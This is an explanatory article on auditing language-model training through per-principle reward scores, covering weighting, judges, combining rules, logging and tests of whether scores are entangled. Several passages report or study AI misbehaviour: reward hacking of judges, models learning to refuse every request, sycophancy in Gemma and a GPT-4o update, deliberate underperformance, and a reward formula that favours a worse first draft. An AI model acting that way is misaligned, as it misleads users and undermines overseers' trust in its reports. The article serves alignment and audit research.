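# Auditing AI training with per-principle reward scores: tracing, contesting and checking value trade-offs

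## What per-principle reward scores are and what they are said to make possible

A per-principle reward score is a number that rates a language model's response on one named quality, such as honesty or harmlessness. Developers who train models on such scores rate each response once per quality, then combine the ratings into the single number that training uses. The older and still common practice is to produce the single number directly. Advocates argue that separate scores make an otherwise opaque process easier to inspect, because people can see which quality drove a change in the model, object if it counted for too much, and compare the finished model with the principles its developer has published.

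### How a model learns from rewards

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a very large body of writing, and then show it examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model's own answers ratings called *rewards*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

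People cannot rate every response by hand at that pace, so developers usually build a second system, a *reward model*, to do it for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose origins Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places in economics, philosophy and optimal control, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a number r, such that the gaps between the numbers match the choices people made. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

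P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is one point above B's, the formula gives a chance of about 73% that a person prefers A. If it is two points above, the chance is about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change them.

The training step also compares responses. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm, the model writes several responses to one prompt. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

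Annotators in this loop don't have to give reasons. They may prefer A for its accuracy, its tone or little more than its length, and the label is the same in each case. The label can also omit how strongly they preferred it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that the compilers of some datasets reduce ratings on a five-point scale to "better" and "worse". A pair rated 5 and 1 then gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

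Combining several scores into one reward makes it harder for a developer to repair a model. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that loses marks for both a factual error and an inappropriate tone, while the model receives only the composite score. The paper adds that a model trained on such a score may learn to refuse every request, since refusing is harmless, and that the developer will then struggle to work out which part of the reward to fix. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning, describes a reward as "a compressed decision that hides how it was earned".

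### From one number to a list

The alternative is to keep the parts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general form as a weighted sum. For a prompt x and a response y,

r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_K s_K(x, y)

Each s is a per-principle score, and each w is the *weight* the developer multiplies it by. The survey lists nineteen methods built around explicit criteria. They cover text, images, audio and AI agents, and not all of them combine their scores with this formula.

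This example uses invented scores to show what a list of per-principle scores adds. A user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. Response A is confident, and response B is hedged and more accurate.

| Principle | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
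| Harmlessness | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.01 |
| Reward | | 0.73 | 0.68 | +0.05 |

The bottom row shows only that training will push the model towards A. The rows above it show that this is because A's advantage in helpfulness outweighed its deficit in honesty. The last column gives each principle's *contribution*, its weight times the difference between the two scores.

Developers obtain the separate scores in two ways. One is to give a neural reward model several outputs, or *heads*, and train each to predict how responses were rated on one attribute. ArmoRM, built by Wang and colleagues, has 19 heads, including ones for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small *gating network* that uses the prompt to set how much each head counts. The other way is to write the criteria in ordinary language and have a second language model, the *judge*, score each response against them. QA-LIGN does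 this with 167 questions under the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, such as whether the assistant clearly indicates when it is unsure. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's whole *constitution*, the document that sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, into 329 scored items.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to check the scores. A head's name is a label on a statistical prediction, and what the head measures depends on what the raters were responding to when they produced the data. With a written criterion, an outsider can read what the developer asked the judge, criticize the wording and propose another, though the text alone doesn't show how the judge applied it.

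### What the proponents claim

Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a reward model gives a response a high score, with 40% of the score based on helpfulness and 60% on length. Anyone can see from this split that the model may favour long answers just because they are long. If the model is also "steerable", a developer can base the score 100% on helpfulness, which should reduce the bias towards length.

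ArmoRM's own scores complicate this appealing picture. Its developers found that most of them correlated strongly with verbosity. Where that holds, part of the 40% for helpfulness actually rewards length, and moving to 100% helpfulness does not remove that part. The developers corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, choosing the multiple so that the correlation fell to zero on a reference dataset. Percentages also work only when every principle favors the same response. In the table above, helpfulness accounts for 360% of A's lead and honesty for −240%. These figures are correct but hard to interpret, and signed contributions are easier to read.

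Dineen and colleagues go further, claiming that QA-LIGN lets developers see exactly which principle, dimension or single question a response violated. They say developers can also trace a spike in refusals to a safety term with too much weight, and can add, remove or rebalance weights without retraining a reward model. The language model itself still needs further training before new weights affect what it writes. The paper calls decomposed rewards a path toward "accountable, auditable alignment". Across six safety test sets, the QA-LIGN model responded unsafely to harmful prompts 18.7% of the time, against 34.9% for a comparison model trained for the same number of steps on ordinary preference pairs. The QA-LIGN model also refused fewer innocent requests. So a developer can train on a list of scores without losing performance, but these results don't show whether a person could use the list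 to find the cause of a spike in refusals.

The best evidence so far that a readable reward can expose a fault comes from Gaebler and colleagues. They had three open models rank candidate responses using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. For one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the fault and replace the bonus with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward rated a piece of writing more consistently whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because of scoring errors. The researchers also used a gentle form of training, picking the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool and fine-tuning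 the model on it. They leave open how well the method works under reinforcement learning, where the model generates new responses in pursuit of the reward.

### Three tasks for an auditor

Proponents claim that an auditor with access to the scores, whether inside or outside the company, could trace a training signal to a principle, contest the weight a principle received, and check the constitution against the model's behaviour. Each of these uses places different requirements on the scores.

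*Tracing* means taking a pair of responses, or a batch of training updates, and finding out which principle moved the model towards one response and away from another. This requires records, and *What Broke & Why* advises developers to log every attempt the model makes in training, in full, with the reward for each component. The auditor also needs the rule that turned the scores into the reward, including the weights at that step. The hardest condition is that the scores vary separately. If the honesty score and the helpfulness score both rise whenever a response gets longer, they are *entangled*, and the split of credit between them reflects the weights much more than the response. Gaebler and colleagues address this by requiring "coherence", meaning that each item captures a single, well-defined behaviour.

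*Contesting a weight* means arguing that a principle counted for too much or too little. In the painkiller example, someone might object that weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.3 for honesty are wrong for medical questions. Changing them to 0.5 and 0.4 would put B ahead by 0.02, where A had led by 0.05, so training would favor B instead. The objector needs to know the weights, and if a gating network sets them for each prompt, that means the weights for medical prompts in particular. Whether a weight is meaningful also depends on how the scores behave. Doubling the weight on a criterion does nothing if every response scores 0.9 on it. A single weight also can't handle a scale whose best point is in the middle, which is why Gaebler and colleagues score excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback as separate items.

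A new weight must then change the model's behaviour on the relevant principle without changing much else. When the same researchers raised the reward for fulfilling requests, their models became both more helpful and more harmful. This is unsurprising, because they had chosen prompts on which the two goals conflict. It still means that people arguing over a weight are usually arguing over what to give up. The scores can measure the trade-off in each option, but they cannot settle whose priorities should win, and Gaebler and colleagues say explicitly that their framework is not meant to.

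*Checking the constitution against behaviour* means testing whether the trained model does what the published document asks. The list of criteria must be complete enough for this, because an auditor has no scores to examine for a principle without a criterion. A criterion can also be listed but not used in training. The experiments used 89 of the 329 items drawn from Claude's constitution, since many of the others describe behaviour that rarely or never arose on the prompts. The judge must also be able to score the item from the information it has. It can seldom tell from one response whether agreement with a user is sincere or flattery, so for sycophancy it compares the response with fresh ones to a version of the prompt that leaves out the user's opinion.

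The scores also have to keep measuring the same thing after a model has been trained to raise them, which is difficult. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, including tricks of phrasing that the judge happens to rate highly. A model that raises its reward this way, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, is *reward hacking*, so a high honesty score from the same judge that supervised training is weak evidence of honesty. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think their design substantially reduces it, since a model would have to exploit all 167 checks at once. But the checks may not fail independently, because one judge model answers all of them and a style it rates highly could raise many scores together.

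All three tasks depend on labels that are faithful as well as readable. The label "helpfulness" on a column of scores is faithful only if the scores rise when responses become more helpful and don't change when responses merely become longer. This property is called *label validity*, and nobody can confirm it by reading the label.

Accountability also requires more than inspection. Inspecting a reward shows its scores and weights, but a developer is accountable when someone else can demand reasons for them and the answer has consequences. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became markedly sycophantic, which OpenAI's published Model Spec discourages. OpenAI later said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been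 limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company considered their view but launched because test results were good, then began withdrawing the update three days later.

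## Turning a constitution into separate scores and weights

A constitution is written in prose, but training requires a number for every response. A developer therefore writes criteria, chooses a scorer, picks a rule for combining the scores, sets the weights and logs the results. Early choices limit what an auditor can find out later. For example, if one criterion measures two things at once, an auditor can't separate them using its logged scores.

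Developers were scoring rules separately by 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". People judged one rule at a time, and a reward model learned to read a rule and a conversation and estimate how likely it was that Sparrow had broken the rule. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), an OpenAI team gave most of the judging to a language model, which answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a response contains a short apology. Both teams added the rule scores to the output of an ordinary reward model trained on people's preferences, so the preference model's part of the reward stayed unexplained.

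### Writing the criteria

Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide Anthropic's constitution into sections and turn each section into criteria. Each criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale that describes each level, and notes for the judge. One criterion covers clever arguments for crossing the constitution's absolute limits. A response scores 0 if the model holds firm, 1 if it wavers (for instance, by offering to yield "just this once"), and 2 if it crosses a limit or comes close. The quotation is useful in an audit because a reader can compare the criterion with its source and object if the criterion misrepresents it.

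The researchers set four requirements for a criterion. *Coverage* means that the criteria together capture a broad range of behaviour, because changing a weight may otherwise shift unlisted behaviour in ways nobody controls. *Coherence* means that each criterion measures one behaviour. They split a criterion on political balance into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, because a single balance score can't distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither. *Monotonicity* means that a higher score always indicates more of the behaviour. Otherwise, a weight has no clear meaning. *Judgeability* means that the judge can score the criterion consistently from the information it has.

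Scoring only what can be judged from a response can leave gaps in coverage. Gaebler and colleagues left out deliberate underperformance, where a model does worse than it could on purpose, because nobody can establish it from one response without knowing what the model is capable of. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of a reward, but an auditor will have to look for this worrying behaviour some other way.

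Dineen and colleagues began QA-LIGN with much less text. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini three principles, had the models write questions to check for them, and lightly edited the results. The 167 questions fall into 40 dimensions, 14 for harmlessness and 13 each for helpfulness and honesty. The honesty dimensions include knowledge boundaries, source reliability and acknowledgement of errors. The definition of honesty therefore comes mostly from the questions the models wrote, and anyone who disagrees with a question has no passage in the constitution to appeal to.

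To save on scoring costs, Gaebler and colleagues cut their 329 criteria to 89. They kept criteria whose scores reached about 0.47 bits of entropy in at least one experiment, which is the entropy of a yes-or-no criterion that comes out "yes" 10% of the time. They also kept every criterion whose weight they planned to change. The entropy cutoff selects for how often a behaviour occurs, regardless of how much it matters. It would drop a criterion for a grave violation that turns up once in a hundred responses, since its entropy is only about 0.08 bits. That matters little in an experiment, but a developer who used the same cutoff in production would need a separate check for rare, grave violations.

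### Choosing a scorer

Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's criteria from eight existing datasets, in which people or language models had rated responses on named attributes, rather than writing their own. They rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained a head to predict each attribute. The heads sit on top of a reward model built from Llama 3 8B, which converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers. Each head is a weighted sum of those numbers, and only the heads were trained, leaving the underlying model unchanged. Five of the 19 heads come from HelpSteer (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and five from UltraFeedback, including honesty and truthfulness. Another five concern computer code, one concerns safety, and three predict overall quality.

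Two of the heads are called helpfulness. The researchers kept them separate because 200 people in the United States produced the ratings for one and GPT-4 produced them for the other, under different instructions. So there is no single helpfulness score. The heads cover only what the datasets' compilers happened to rate, and none of them rated sycophancy.

Once a criterion is written, a judge model scores responses against it. QA-LIGN's judge is a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safety training, because safety-trained models often refuse to assess harmful text. For each question, the judge returns a verdict and a one-sentence reason, or "NA" if the question doesn't apply. Mu and colleagues found that language models classify specific features, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. On 518 responses that the researchers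 had labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest.

Scoring many criteria separately can also give a steadier total than one overall grade. If 25 equally weighted scores each have an independent error of 0.2, their average has an error of 0.04. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes this argument but warns that errors shared across criteria, such as a judge's consistent bias, do not average away.

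Ordinary programs can score some criteria without a judge. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, programs score every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a judge decides. An auditor who reruns a program gets the same score every time. Scoring by program suits agents because their actions leave records that a program can check, but no one has a program that measures qualities such as whether an answer is condescending.

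The meaning of a zero also varies between scorers. Under Gaebler and colleagues' instructions, a response scores 0 for giving in to clever arguments if the model resisted them or if the user never made any. For one set of responses, the team entered zeros on three criteria without running the test. A column of zeros may therefore mean that the model behaved well, that the situation never arose, or that nobody measured it. QA-LIGN's "NA" is better for an audit in this respect.

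### Scoring by comparison with an altered prompt

Those three criteria cover sycophancy and discrimination, which a judge can't score from one response. Sycophancy depends on whether a model's verdict changes with what the user wants to hear. The first version of the sycophancy criterion was based on features such as praise, but good work deserves praise, and a model that learns to withhold it may become colder without becoming more independent.

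The comparison with a fresh response, mentioned in the previous section, tests this. The judge writes the opinion-free prompt itself, keeping everything the task requires. Suppose a user says they dislike a mathematical solution and the model rates it 3 out of 5, but the fresh response rates it 5. The judge records that the original response moved towards the user's wishes, and scores how far on a scale from 0 to 4. It ignores differences in tone, wording and length. Movement towards the user counts as sycophancy, while movement away counts under a separate criterion, "performative independence", so that a model can't escape the penalty by disagreeing for show.

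Discrimination is scored in a similar way. Gaebler and colleagues borrow the legal idea of disparate treatment, under which a low rating for a woman applying for a job is discriminatory only if an otherwise identical man would have received a different one. The judge removes names, pronouns and other demographic details that are irrelevant to the task, then scores how much the substance of the answer changes. The score can show that a model treated people differently, but an auditor has to read the responses to find out which group was treated worse.

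Two answers to the same prompt also differ by chance, so the researchers average over many comparisons. A single sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence about the response it rates, even though it counts directly toward that response's reward.

### Choosing a combining rule

The simplest rule is the weighted sum, which helps auditors because one criterion's contribution doesn't depend on the other scores. But it also lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. If a checklist has one critical criterion of weight 4 and four easy ones of weight 1 each, a response that meets only the critical criterion gets 4/8, the same as one that meets only the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as an opening for reward hacking.

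Developers can protect essential criteria by adding a condition to the weighted sum. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum. This condition makes the reward jump at the threshold. If an essential score rises from 0.49 to 0.50, which turns a failure into a partial pass, the reward can go from zero to the full weighted sum. Crediting that whole gain to the 0.01 improvement would be misleading.

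A developer can also give the judge all the criteria at once and have it return one number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this implicit aggregation and notes that it spares developers from tuning weights by hand. It's close to useless for an audit because the criteria are written down but there are no separate scores to log.

QA-LIGN combines scores in stages. Of its 167 questions, 42 are true-or-false gates and the rest ask for a letter grade, which becomes 1 for an A, 0.5 for a B, 0.1 for a C, −0.5 for a D and −1 for an F. If a response fails a gate, the whole dimension scores −1. Otherwise the dimension takes its lowest grade. Each principle's score is the average of its dimensions, and then

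r = min(harmlessness, mean of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness)

Three invented responses show how the rule behaves.

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The rule exists for cases like response R, where more helpfulness cannot make up for a low harmlessness score. But harmlessness alone also sets the reward for P, which is not a harmful response, because this happens whenever harmlessness is lower than the average of the other two scores. Making P more helpful would therefore add nothing to its reward. The effective weights on the three principles are 0, 0 and 1 for P and a third each for Q, although nobody wrote down the weights for P.

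Dineen and colleagues say that a single safety violation caps the total reward, but averaging the scores makes this less certain. If all 14 harmlessness dimensions apply, a response that fails one outright and gets top marks on the others still scores 12/14, or about 0.86, for harmlessness. The score turns negative only if the response fails at least eight.

There is one more step. The QA-LIGN model writes a draft, reflects on it and writes a revision, and the judge scores both versions. If R₁ is the reward for the draft and R₂ the reward for the revision, the training signal is R₁ + R₂, plus 10(R₂ − R₁) if the revision is better or minus (R₁ − R₂) if it isn't. This simplifies to

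2R₂ + 9 × max(0, R₂ − R₁)

For a given revision, a worse draft can raise the signal a lot, and a better one never raises it. A revision scoring 0.6 produces a signal of 2.1 after a draft scoring 0.5, but 11.1 after a draft scoring −0.5. The researchers found that harmful drafts persisted after 100 training steps and expected longer training to improve them. The formula gives little reason to expect that, except to the extent that good drafts lead to good revisions. An auditor who had all 167 scores but not the formula would miss this incentive to write a bad first draft.

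### Setting the weights

Hand-set weights are the easiest to audit because they form a short list and somebody chose them. Examples are the equal thirds in QA-LIGN's mean and the 10 in its bonus. *RUBAS* has a slightly longer list because it fixes separate weights for each type of data. All harmless tasks share one weight on tool use, for example, and other tasks can have a different one. Its developers chose the weights by testing alternatives, then kept them fixed so that others could reproduce the reward.

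A visible weight can still mislead readers about how much a criterion affects the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may score good and bad responses far apart on one criterion and close together on another. Suppose both criteria have a weight of 0.5. If the judge gives the good response 0.9 and the bad one 0.1 on the first criterion, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the second, the first adds 0.4 to the gap in reward and the second adds 0.1. The first criterion therefore counts four times as much, despite the equal weights.

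Fitted weights depend on rankings, so an auditor needs to know who made the rankings. Mu and colleagues derived their rankings from written rules. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief apology and refusal ranks above a judgmental refusal, which ranks above an answer containing the forbidden material. They then searched for weights that made the total reward follow these rankings, applying a penalty whenever the better response scored less than one point above the worse one. Anyone with the written policy can check the resulting rewards against it, one pair of responses at a time.

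Gaebler and colleagues put the full constitution in each model's prompt, showed the model several responses and asked which best followed the constitution's principles. They removed the winner and asked again until they had a complete ranking. They then used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two responses, to find the 89 weights that made 800 such rankings most probable. Under this model, the chance of choosing a response in each round is proportional to e raised to its reward. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the top response wins the first round with a probability of about 67%, and the middle one wins the next round with a probability of about 73%, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 49%.

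The researchers used the same model to rank and score the responses, and then trained it. The weights therefore record how one model applies the constitution, which isn't the same as what the constitution says. Although all three models had read the same constitution, Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, as the previous section described, while Qwen3 14B's was close to zero and GPT-OSS 20B's was negative. The researchers also fitted a version in which desirable behaviour can't have a negative weight and undesirable behaviour can't have a positive one, apart from the two criteria on political argument. That rules out a positive weight on sycophancy, but the relative sizes of the weights still come from the model's rankings.

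ArmoRM sets its weights separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues thought a fixed list would be too rigid, since safety should count heavily for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all for requests for help with mathematics. Their gating network turns each prompt into 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. They trained it on ten datasets of preference pairs while keeping the heads fixed.

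Multipliers like these can't penalise anything, including length, so the verbosity correction described earlier adjusts each score before the gate applies. With rᵢ for the score from head i and gᵢ for its multiplier, the final reward is

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉(x, y), where r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

The researchers set each λ by rank correlation on UltraFeedback. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and honesty a weight of 0.3, and their λ values are 0.5 and 0.4. In terms of the original scores, the reward is 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × honesty − 0.47 × verbosity. Verbosity therefore has a weight of −0.47, even though the gate's output for it is zero. The sample code on the model's Hugging Face page, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, multiplies the gate's output by a correction matrix to get what it labels the final coefficients, which are the weights an auditor needs.

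The gate takes only the prompt as input, so two responses to the same prompt always share the same weights, which keeps contributions simple to calculate. The harder problem is that nobody chose the weights. The gate learned them from pairs of responses labelled without reasons, and rewording a question may change them. An auditor can measure the weights on a sample of medical prompts, for example, but there is no policy on medical prompts to read.

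### What to log

These records are large but manageable. In QA-LIGN, the judge answers 167 questions about each response. With five responses per prompt and 16 prompts per update, that makes 13,360 verdicts per update, or twice that when the judge scores both draft and revision. At the doubled rate, 100 updates produce about 2.7 million verdicts, which would take up roughly half a gigabyte at 200 characters each.

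Gaebler and colleagues show that publishing such records is feasible, at least for a research project. They released their prompts, responses, criteria, judges' reasons, rankings, fitted weights and training sets, along with 445 sets of trained model adjustments. Outsiders can refit the weights and repeat the selection of training responses without paying for the judging again.

For a later audit, a developer should log at least the following:

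- The text and version of every criterion, with its scale and notes for the judge. Gaebler and colleagues revised their wording over several passes, and scores from two versions may not measure the same thing.
- The exact version of the judge, with its prompt, worked examples and settings. If heads do the scoring, the log needs their trained parameters.
- The raw scores of every response in the group, including those that training made less likely, with the judge's reasons. The log should mark "not applicable" and "not measured" separately from zero. For scores based on an altered prompt, it should include that prompt and the fresh response.
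- The combining rule as the code applied it, including gates, caps, bonuses and corrections. Some of these change during training. Sparrow's developers, for example, rescaled its rule and preference scores by running averages before adding them.
- The weights in force at each training step, after any correction. If a gating network sets them, the log needs the weights for each prompt, and if a developer fitted them, it needs the rankings behind the fit.

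## Measuring whether the scores vary separately

Two columns in such a log can have different names but hold nearly the same information. Anyone with the raw scores can check for this, using methods psychologists developed to find out whether the parts of a test measure different things.

### Counting the independent scores

The auditor needs many prompts with several responses to each, preferably responses the model wrote during training. Responses to some prompts score low on every criterion, which would make the criteria look related, so the auditor first subtracts the prompt's average score for each criterion from its responses' scores. This removes nothing that affects training, which depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

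Next, the auditor calculates the correlation, r, between the scores for each pair of criteria. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The auditor puts the results in a correlation matrix, a table with a row and a column for each criterion.

Factor analysis estimates how many underlying quantities could produce that correlation table. A simple version uses the table's eigenvalues, which show how the total variation divides among uncorrelated combinations of the scores. With five criteria, the eigenvalues add up to 5. If the scores are uncorrelated, each eigenvalue is 1. If every pair correlates at 0.93, the largest is 1 + 4 × 0.93 = 4.72, so one combination accounts for 94% of the variation and the five scores give the auditor roughly the same information.

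The other 6% may still be useful. Helpfulness and honesty conflict on only some prompts, and a judge might distinguish them well on those prompts even if the many ordinary ones keep the overall correlation high. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation on responses chosen or written to be high in one quality and low in the other.

### When a correlation is not a fault

Accurate answers are usually more helpful than wrong ones, so faithful scores for honesty and helpfulness ought to correlate. Human ratings show how strong this correlation can be. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people in the United States rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with at least three people rating each response. The final dataset has 21,362 responses. The table compares it with its predecessor, HelpSteer, which ArmoRM's developers used.

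| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The researchers think correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness because stronger models wrote the newer responses. Nearly all of these were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so their helpfulness depended mainly on factual accuracy. If so, the 0.94 correlation largely reflects which responses were scored, and an auditor can't assume it holds for a different set.

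Some of the correlation may come from the raters. People who form a good general impression of something tend to rate it highly on every specific quality. Psychologists have documented this *halo effect* since 1920. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect. If that figure measures reliability, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. The averages for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, but they couldn't correlate above 0.92 unless the raters' errors on the two attributes were related. The calculation is rough and the margin small, but it suggests that people who overrated a response's correctness tended to overrate its helpfulness too.

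*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, tries to isolate the halo. Judges' raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers tend to be good at several things. After a statistical model accounted for the quality of each essay, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across twelve judges. But this remaining correlation depends on which raters the model covers. For one group of human raters, it was 0.00 to 0.26 when the model covered only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it covered humans and judges together. The paper warns against comparing such figures across studies that calibrate differently, so an auditor has no general threshold above which a halo counts as large.

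### Breaking the link in the data

A cleaner method is to remove the real correlation in advance. An auditor could write equal numbers of responses that are helpful and honest, helpful and dishonest, unhelpful and honest, and unhelpful and dishonest. Helpfulness and honesty are then uncorrelated, so any correlation between the scores comes from the scorer.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether ratings of morality and grammar vary separately. They took 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and wrote four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. People's average ratings for morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of two grammatically flawless sentences at −3.77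 for one about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 for one about paying for clean water.

A second set of sentences described the same actions with watches, clocks and other objects of known price in the background. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral judgments of the action, and at 0.3 or less with the price. The closed models did better on grammar but still had trouble with economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's grammar ratings correlated at 0.09 with morality, and its economic ratings at 0.46.

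The confusion ran mostly one way. Morality distorted the models' ratings for grammar and price, while their moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly changed with grammar. A correlation matrix can't show this, because a correlation is the same in both directions. An auditor who found that honesty and harmlessness scores varied together could use the crossed design to find out which was distorting the other. The experiment used single sentences and qualities that no constitution is likely to list together, so its numbers don't carry over to scores for honesty or harmlessness.

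### Conflicting results on judges

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the starkest evidence that judges' scores for different criteria are entangled. The study used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, rated answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one reply. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93. Scores for correctness, completeness and style were also very consistent from question to question, so a judge's scores on a criterion can look reliable even when they don't separate it from the others.

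This is partly because the answers came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny system from 2022, to GPT-4. A very weak model's answers fail on almost everything, which raises the correlations even if the judge is faithful.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper by Feuer and other colleagues, found that the criteria merged less completely. Its factor analysis covered 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded on one factor at 0.80 to 0.84, meaning that each correlated with it about that strongly. Safety and conciseness barely loaded on it, at 0.10 and −0.10. GPT-4o therefore seems to have scored correctness, completeness and style as one broad quality, and safety and conciseness fairly separately.

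Feuer and colleagues also measured how well a judge's five scores predicted its overall verdict. They fitted a formula using the scores, their squares and their products, and calculated R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the formula accounts for. R² was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.48 for QwQ-32B with reasoning and 0.29 for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's R² fell to about 0.10.

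The judges were told to reconsider the importance of each criterion for every question, and a single formula can't capture weights that change. This could explain the low R², but it is a weak defence of the judges if the scores really do correlate at 0.93, because almost any weighting would then produce the same verdict. The low R² doesn't matter when a program calculates the reward from logged scores, because the program's formula fully explains that reward. It is a serious warning about implicit aggregation, where the written criteria may explain only a small part of the judge's single overall score.

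Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) got a much more favourable result in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated every summary. For each model and each group of raters, the researchers compared every pair of criteria using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and negative when they disagree systematically.

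| Source of scores | Average alpha between criteria | Average ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

By this measure, the judges on average separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, and much more sharply than the crowd workers, but they differed from the experts on which criteria went together. The experts' ratings for consistency and fluency were similar, with an alpha of 0.43, whereas Gemma's had an alpha of −0.42. Gemma's most similar pair was coherence and fluency, with an alpha of 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts.

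Alpha is also a doubtful measure for this purpose, because it counts a difference in level as disagreement. If a judge gives four summaries 5, 4, 5 and 4 for consistency and 2, 1, 2 and 1 for fluency, the correlation is 1 but alpha is −0.40. The scores here may have differed in level in a similar way. Both judges gave high scores for consistency but usually scored fluency lower than the experts, whose median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries. An auditor should use correlations, because a constant difference in level doesn't affect the gap in reward between two responses.

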